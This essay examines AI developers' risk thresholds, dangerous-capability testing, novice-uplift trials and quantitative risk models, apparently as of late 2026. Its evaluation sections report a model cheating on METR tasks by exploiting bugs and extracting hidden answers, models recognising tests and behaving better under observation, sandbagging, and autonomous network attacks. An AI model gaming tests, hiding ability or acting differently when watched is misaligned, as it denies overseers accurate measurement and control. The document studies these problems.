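OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, which its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

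Crossing the highest threshold therefore changed who could use which abilities but did not stop the release. A fixed testing timetable can also give little warning. Seven months passed between the first High designation and the first Critical one, so a company that tested every six months might have run only one round of tests in between.

Anthropic also separates access from release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

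The company's most contestable decision concerned an earlier version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 9 June, states that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not reached CB-2, which the company had redefined two weeks earlier. Under the previous definition, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new definition requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist.

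ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic characterised the change as a clarification. In its changelog, Anthropic explains that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. The new definition is stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons only as damaging as COVID-19. But a model must now be much more capable to reach the level. Mythos 5 might not have met the old definition either, since significant uplift for a well-resourced team doesn't imply a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Still, Anthropic describes the model's ability in terms much closer to the old definition than to the new one.

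For other models, Anthropic has relied on comparisons with its existing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Comparing models saves work, but any mistake about the reference model carries over to the new one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that two models can perform similarly on general tests even when one is better in a narrow, dangerous field.

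A company can also change its safeguards without changing a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the safeguards still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the lifted blocks were false alarms, the change helped researchers far more than attackers. But the 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through, which matters more for safety.

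### Objections and replies

Critics complain that the thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. Two experts could easily disagree about when a model "significantly" helps a novice. Anthropic had the same difficulty in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then one of its thresholds for AI research. It decided that the model could not, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with releasing the model but argued that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for later models.

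Two weeks after that decision, Anthropic replaced its two thresholds for AI research with a single one, set at about the level of the higher of the two. It has since revised the definition twice. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

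Anthropic defends its policy's flexible wording by arguing that detailed rules become outdated. Fixed tests can miss new dangers or trigger safeguards for harmless models, and a fixed list of controls may not suit the models of two years later. The policy therefore mostly recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, without specifying how. Anthropic acknowledges as a drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would prefer third parties to judge these arguments, ideally under national regulation.

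For now, companies largely judge themselves. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. For example, it aimed to build a system that finds ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific and useful, but Anthropic both chose it and carried out the comparison.

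Outside review is growing slowly. Anthropic must obtain it only if a risk report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review. Anthropic says it lacks well-established organisations to turn to. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by committing to use them.

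The most serious objection is that companies loosen their commitments when competition makes them hard to keep. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Many readers took this as a promise to pause otherwise. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model at or near the threshold for automated AI research in two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It also moved its target of security against the most capable attackers to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

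Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest safeguards determine the pace of development, and the careful developer can no longer do research on the most advanced models. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor.

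Williams and Freund were initially negative about the change but find Anthropic's argument largely convincing. They point out that the old promise already had an escape clause for this situation, and that a threshold that triggers a costly pause gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably break. But they also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, so voluntary thresholds become weaker as competition increases.

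California's SB 53 limits this problem only slightly. A large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its published framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so a breach of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* isn't necessarily a breach of SB 53.

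## How well do dangerous-capability tests measure what they stand for?

A company that intends to respect its own thresholds still has to find out whether a model has crossed one. Developers test the model because they cannot determine its abilities from its code. To get from the result to a decision, they must infer the model's real ability from its score, then how much more often people would succeed with its help, and finally what the next model will be able to do.

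Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. It might have scored higher with another prompt, or lower if its training data hadn't contained some of the questions. Even if the score accurately reflects what the model knows, a novice may be unable to use its answers in a laboratory, and the model's successor may be released before anyone has checked whether novices can.

### From the score to the model's ability

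Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded if the evaluators had asked differently. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to frontier AI development, but this argument does not depend on that aim.

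Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type in a security benchmark. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and let it work in several steps, and it then exploited 71% of those flaws at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The first test had understated the model's ability by a factor of at least 14.

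Nobody can prove that elicitation is complete, but evaluators who worry about misuse only have to get more out of a model than attackers will. A developer can help by providing a version without safety training or by training a copy on the dangerous task. Attackers who stole the model could modify it in the same ways. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a hostile state.

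Simulated tests can also understate ability. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. All three real runs succeeded, a higher success rate than in simulation, probably because the researchers showed the model its error messages until each program ran, whereas in simulation it didn't always check its own work. This is weak evidence, since three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

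Faulty questions limit how high a model can score. If a tenth of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 90%, and a developer who has set the warning level at 92% will never get a warning. In 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers to chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions.

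Leaked questions cause the opposite error, because a model can score well from memory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had people without biology experience answer questions from several tests. A few participants found full questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. Developers can't as easily undo the effect of leaked questions on a model that has already trained on them.

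Even a flawless test eventually becomes saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Safety tests lose much of their value well before that point, because developers hope for a low score. METR (2026) explains that, until recently, companies could help rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The test could no longer show that the model was safe, although the result didn't prove it dangerous. Harder tests help only for a while, since models seem to beat most of them within months.

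### One model, three results

METR is a non-profit organisation that measures what frontier models can do. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The result then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

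| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. In the earlier example, with a warning level at 14 hours and a threshold at 40 hours, a developer using the standard method would do nothing, while one who left the cheating out would conclude the model was well past the threshold.

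None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out gave METR no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for this estimate, which is why the interval runs to 11,400 hours. The cheating may also depend partly on how METR worded its instructions.

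METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't significantly ahead of its competitors. That conclusion may well be correct, but it isn't an independent measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

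### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can detect that it is being tested without anyone having planned this, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect when a car was in a laboratory. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They measured it from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This method would miss cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it, so the true figure could be higher.

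The same research found evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they thought they were being tested, so good behaviour in tests is less reassuring. In tests of ability, the similar danger is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. If a model that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time recognised the test in 20.6% of runs and deliberately failed all of those, it would score about 48%. A twofold margin would easily cover this difference. But a model that recognised nearly every test could hide almost all of its ability, which no reasonable margin would cover.

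If evaluators suspect a model of sandbagging, they can train it on examples of correct work, which should bring out the abilities it was holding back. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to fail for superhuman abilities, because nobody could write the examples.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment and conceal misbehaviour, but still found the overall picture somewhat reassuring. The model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI caught and reported it, which suggests that the company would also have noticed something worse. METR might therefore worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR points out that outsiders can't settle this with tests before release, since they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

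### From ability to a person's success

Researchers can test whether a model helps people by giving it to some at random and withholding it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, which the non-profit Active Site ran in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

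The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' filters for dangerous biology requests were off.

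Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks stood in for recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

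The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus:

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |
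| Growing cells: result among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with AI models did slightly worse on the core tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant. That group did better at growing cells, but the advantage was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session.

### What nine completions can show

If two more people with AI models had completed the core tasks, their group would have been ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. According to Hong and colleagues, a trial with so few completions had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

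The trial contradicts the forecast for the group with AI models. If 27% of novices with models could complete the core tasks, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. But the forecasters also overestimated the group without models. They expected models to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a factor of 2.25, and that ratio is still inside the interval. So the trial is strong evidence that the work was harder than experts thought, but much weaker evidence that the models didn't help.

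After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

This pooled estimate is the best summary of the trial, but it has limits. The researchers chose the analysis after the fact. The estimate covers a single task, while an attacker would have to complete a long sequence of them. Its upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by people who had just learned how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might stop many novices before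 the first task.

### Written tests give a different answer

Zhang and colleagues measured a much larger effect on written tests. Their 57 novices worked on biology problems from eight test sets, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but they had a time advantage that somewhat favored them, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some people in the internet group secretly used a model.

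Models often did better alone than with a novice. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, experts scored 22% on average, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. A developer who tests only the model would therefore overestimate what these novices could achieve with it. But people learn, and more practised users could score much closer to what the models score alone.

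Many biologists attribute the poor laboratory results to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in the Hong trial seemed to agree, since both groups named YouTube, where they could watch someone work, as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more weren't significantly better at growing cells.

There is now good evidence that wrong advice also held them back. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, which begins with a purely theoretical choice of parts and method. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI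 group with requesting the right parts, but many of them had requested several parts and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked.

Of those 29, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the practical work could be as high as 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted. It may be lower than 41%, because people who chose the right parts may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, nearly half of the 56 failed at a step that a better model could have done for them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

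Nobody seems to have published such a trial. As of early November 2026, the 2025 experiment remains the largest laboratory test of novices, and the models it tested are several generations old. METR's post, written by a member of the team, explains why the evidence arrives so late. Four people worked on the experiment for over a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while the participants were in the laboratory. The experiment cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so money is less of an obstacle than finding experienced staff.

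METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker written tests that developers apply to each model. This resembles the trial-level validation of medical surrogates, but at that rate it would take about six years to produce a dozen data points, which cancer researchers often find insufficient. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial turns out badly, which is possible for a model on its own servers but not for one that people have already downloaded.

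### Attacks on simulated networks

In cybersecurity, a model can carry out much of an attack itself, so the user's skill matters less and a test can measure something closer to the harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on simulated computer networks it has built, called cyber ranges. In one range, "The Last Ones", taking over a company's network requires 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described Anthropic's model as a step up over previous frontier models. The model was the first to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

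In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six between versions of the model could be chance (p ≈ 0.37). A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of progress. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done so before.

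The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that the range had no active defenders and no security monitoring, which most large companies have. Their absence could make a large difference over 32 steps. Suppose that defenders have a 5% chance of catching and stopping the attacker at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 is 0.95³² ≈ 0.19, so a model that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time would succeed only about 12% of the time.

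The model could still be dangerous, because an attacker who tried ten such companies would have a 71% chance of getting into at least one, and copies of a model can attack many targets at once. Real defenders' chance of catching the attacker at each step might also be much higher or lower than 5%, and a model might learn to avoid detection if the test range penalised actions that defenders would notice. The result therefore shows that the model can plan and complete a long attack, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed against a well-defended company. In 2026, models under test broke into real organisations' systems, so some live networks are vulnerable too.

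With both ranges completed, AISI is running into saturation. It is already building harder ones with active defences, according to The Decoder.

### From today's model to the next

The UK results also show how quickly a test result can go out of date. AISI notes that large jumps in capability can occur between versions of the same model, without a new model release. The warning levels that developers set also depend on the assumption that a model will acquire some weaker, harmless ability (a precursor ability) before the dangerous one.

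Some skills build on others. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) accepts that a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can write complicated ones with hidden back doors. Biology provides some support as well. Models overtook experts on written virology questions in early 2025, but that summer they still gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core laboratory tasks. In this case the written ability came first, although nobody knows by how long.

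Evaluators also reason directly from one model to its successor. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to create danger from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and escaping control. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it checked whether that model was an incremental improvement. It found no worrying changes in the model's design or training incentives, and the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was in line with the trend.

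With a four-month doubling time, that horizon should have grown to roughly nine and a half hours by late June 2026. METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, is close to this prediction, while 270 hours is far above it. But METR had already used the trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead. If evaluators believe whichever measurement fits the trend, they can't use their measurements to detect a break in it.

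The precursor premise can fail in several ways. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than the developer assumed when setting its margin. Both may appear together because they have a common cause, such as a better training method that improves planning in every field. Or the dangerous ability may not need the precursor, for instance if a model attacks a system in a way no human would have tried. Precursors in a nuclear plant are different because engineers know from the plant's design which safety systems are left when the outside power fails. No comparable design shows how a model's abilities depend on each other.

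How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If a new model is unexpectedly good at helping attackers, thorough testing can still reveal this before release. Barnett and Thiergart consider a model with harmful aims of its own a harder case, because it could cause damage during training or internal use, in which case a test after training would come too late.

### Asking developers to state their assumptions

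In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers who rely on tests should publish the assumptions behind them, justify each one and let outside experts review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that would help an attacker. These are the main assumptions and the authors' assessment of them in 2024:

| Assumption | Could developers justify it? |
|---|---|
| The evaluators have considered every important path to harm | Possibly for misuse; much harder for a model acting on its own |
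| A model that fails the test can't do the dangerous task | Possibly for misuse, if the evaluators know the field as well as attackers do; unclear for a model acting on its own |
| The evaluators have brought out enough of the model's ability | Possibly for misuse; unclear for a model acting on its own |
| The precursor ability has to appear before the dangerous one | Not rigorously at present |
| The gap between them is wide enough for the next test to catch | No |
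| The developer tracks everything that makes its models more capable | Feasible, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Not yet, because nobody has a track record |

The second assumption is strict because it requires success in the test to be necessary for success in the real task. A written virology test would not meet this condition if a novice could succeed at the real task by following videos and correcting mistakes with help from a model that did badly on the written questions.

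The case for publishing assumptions is much stronger than the case for what the proposal says should follow. Publishing them would let anyone who disagrees with a developer see which assumption to dispute. For example, if METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol had given only the 11.3 hours from its standard method, readers would not have known that another reasonable choice gave 71 hours.

Barnett and Thiergart also suggest that regulators could stop a company from developing high-risk systems further unless its assumptions hold with very high probability. They think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, so the rule could halt work on any such system whose safety argument depends on precursor tests. People who share their view of the danger may welcome that. A government that doesn't share it could still require the list of assumptions and respond to a weak one with a wider margin,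 more frequent tests or tighter access.

Either version needs competent reviewers, because developers could otherwise fill the list with standard phrases. A specific assumption is harder to fake and easier to check later. For example, a developer might state that its next model will reach expert level on a written test at least six months before it doubles novices' success in a laboratory. Reviewers could check that claim against the next trial, and if it was wrong, the developer would have to lower its warning level.

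## Can test results be turned into an estimate of harm?

A developer who knows that its model doubles novices' success at a laboratory task still doesn't know how many deaths that adds. The answer also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one does. Risk modellers combine these quantities in an equation:

added harm per year = sum over groups of actors of (attempts per year × change in success probability × damage per success)

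Suppose criminals attack 1,000 small companies a year, a model raises their success rate from 3% to 5%, and each successful attack costs the victim $200,000. The added harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $4 million a year.

This version assumes that the model changes only the success rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version, which subtracts the total harm without AI from the total harm with it. If the model in the example also doubles the number of attacks, the harm rises from 1,000 × 0.03 × $200,000 = $6 million to 2,000 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $20 million. The added harm is $14 million, and an analyst who ignored the extra attacks would miss more than two-thirds of it.

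### Where the numbers could come from

| Term | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Police reports, victim surveys and incident databases, which miss many failed attacks | A handful of known attempts, such as those by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s |
| Success without AI | Older incident data, mostly about attacks that succeeded | Trials in which novices have only the internet |
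| Success with AI | Attacks on simulated networks, or experts' reading of test scores | Trials in which novices use AI models for harmless tasks |
| Damage per success | Insurance claims and victim surveys | Past epidemics and simulations |

Nobody has data on how many people would attempt an attack only because a model made it look feasible. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited for an estimate and assigned no values to attempts or damage.

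The total cost of even common crimes is hard to estimate. One estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

### Working backwards from a tolerable risk

A regulator can also run the equation in reverse, as the NRC did for reactors. Suppose a society tolerates at most one added catastrophe in 1,000 years, and 50 groups a year make a serious attempt:

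10⁻³ added events a year ÷ 50 attempts a year = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per attempt

A model can therefore raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000 without exceeding the limit. If groups with the model succeed less often than that, the increase must also be below the limit. Showing this directly would take 3 ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 150,000 trials without a success, by the rule of three.

A trial with 150,000 participants would cost about $1.9 billion at the cost per person of the 2025 laboratory trial of novices, and participants would still be carrying out a harmless stand-in for an attack. Even if all 77 people with AI models in the 2025 trial had failed, the upper bound on their success rate would have been about 3.9%, nearly 2,000 times the limit.

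The number of attempts is the least certain input. If it were 500 a year instead of 50, the required number of trials would grow to 1.5 million.

### Splitting the path into steps

Modellers avoid such large trials by dividing an attack into steps that succeed often enough to measure. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 11.5% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole attack succeeds in about 2 of every 100,000 attempts (0.115⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵). Testing each step 100 times would give a rough estimate of its success rate, so 500 trials would replace 150,000.

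Multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If all five estimates are twice their true values, the product is 2⁵ = 32 times the true value. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the combined error is typically a factor of about five. But the errors can easily have a common cause. For example, evaluators who bring out too little of a model's ability will probably underestimate its help at every step.

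Success at different steps can be correlated too. Suppose that a tenth of groups are skilled and complete any step 70% of the time, while the rest complete any step 5% of the time. The average for each step is again 11.5%, so testing each step on a fresh sample of groups and multiplying the results gives the same 2 × 10⁻⁵. But a skilled group completes all five steps 17% of the time, so the true rate across all groups is about 1.7%, more than 800 times higher. Butler and Finelli's warning about multiplying the failure rates of separate programs also applies here.

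Modellers can reduce this error by estimating each group's chances separately. Anterola and colleagues do so in their biological model, but their cyber model leaves out correlation between steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume independence, although AI abilities tend to improve together. Modelling the correlations is laborious because five quantities have 10 possible pairwise correlations and ten have 45.

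Attackers may also have several ways to complete a step. If each of three independent routes works 10% of the time and a group can try them all, the step succeeds 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time. A model that includes only one route would estimate the risk of the whole attack at little more than a third of its true value.

### What experts think a score means

Few tests measure a step of a real attack directly, so modellers ask experts what a test score implies. In this method, called expert elicitation, the experts answer precise questions under rules meant to reduce bias. They usually estimate alone, discuss their reasons with each other and then revise their estimates privately. The NRC also uses expert elicitation.

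In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to turn test results into an estimate of harm for one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group develops malware and installs it on a large company's systems. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management. They invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity from universities, think tanks, research laboratories and government. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the questions.

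The test was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that its makers rank by how long the fastest human team needed. The experts looked at five exercises, which had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. They started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance without AI. On average, they thought the models of the time would raise it to 30–35%, and a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%.

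The averages hide a split. The experts worked in two groups, and the appendix gives these estimates for an exercise that had taken humans about four hours:

| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but moved the two groups further apart. The final average was 48%, which none of the five experts believed. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. Group B thought self-contained puzzles reveal little about the messier work of creating real malware. With so few people, we can't tell whether the groups differed because of their members or because of who spoke persuasively.

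A trial in which some hackers have the model and others don't could resolve this disagreement, but more puzzles wouldn't. The disagreement has become less hypothetical, since Anterola and colleagues report that the best models now solve about 93% of Cybench. Nobody seems to have measured whether criminals with those models succeed at this step 33% or 60% of the time.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

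In December 2025, SaferAI and its co-authors applied the approach to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The model for each scenario multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per successful attempt. The team took the baseline values, which assume no use of AI, from police, industry and press sources, and one specialist reviewed each scenario.

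Of 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to estimate how AI would change the values used to estimate harm from ransomware attacks on small businesses. Some values depended on the hardest Cybench exercise an AI system could solve, and others on the hardest task it could solve in BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Each expert had to consider ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates per round. They gave a best guess and an interval for each estimate, following a procedure that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out in general form.

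A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the answers. Each of its many runs picked one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Taking all the values in a run from the same expert is a good choice, because an expert who overestimates one quantity may overestimate the others too.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success. The width of their uncertainty intervals also did not reliably reflect how far their estimates were from the other experts'. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, although an expert should arguably give a wider interval when their estimate is far from the rest. One expert gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that starting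 value.

This process did not compare the model's output with real attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and find where experts disagree. They assume that attackers get around every safeguard, and they leave out defenders' use of AI. Both choices make the estimates higher than they would be for a well-protected model and well-prepared victims.

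### Language models as stand-in experts

Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower. When these estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large using the experts' figures as using the model's. Agreement on probabilities, which are bounded, is therefore weak evidence of agreement on total risk.

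The language model also produced a puzzling finding, that AI would reduce the risk from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. It did expect AI tools to cause attackers some trouble, but part of the reduction was a by-product of narrow intervals. The team calculated the mean of an unbounded quantity as:

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the starting estimate is 100 attackers, with a range from 10 to 990 and a mean of 233. If the language model raises the best guess to 110 but gives a range from 60 to 160, the mean falls to 110. The simulation would then show AI reducing the number of attackers by more than half, even though the language model's best guess was that AI slightly increases it.

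Asking more language models may add little independent information. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of models' estimates of that risk ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of estimates from 1,321 AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement could reflect the training data they share. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is circular, and that a more capable model might bias its answers on purpose.

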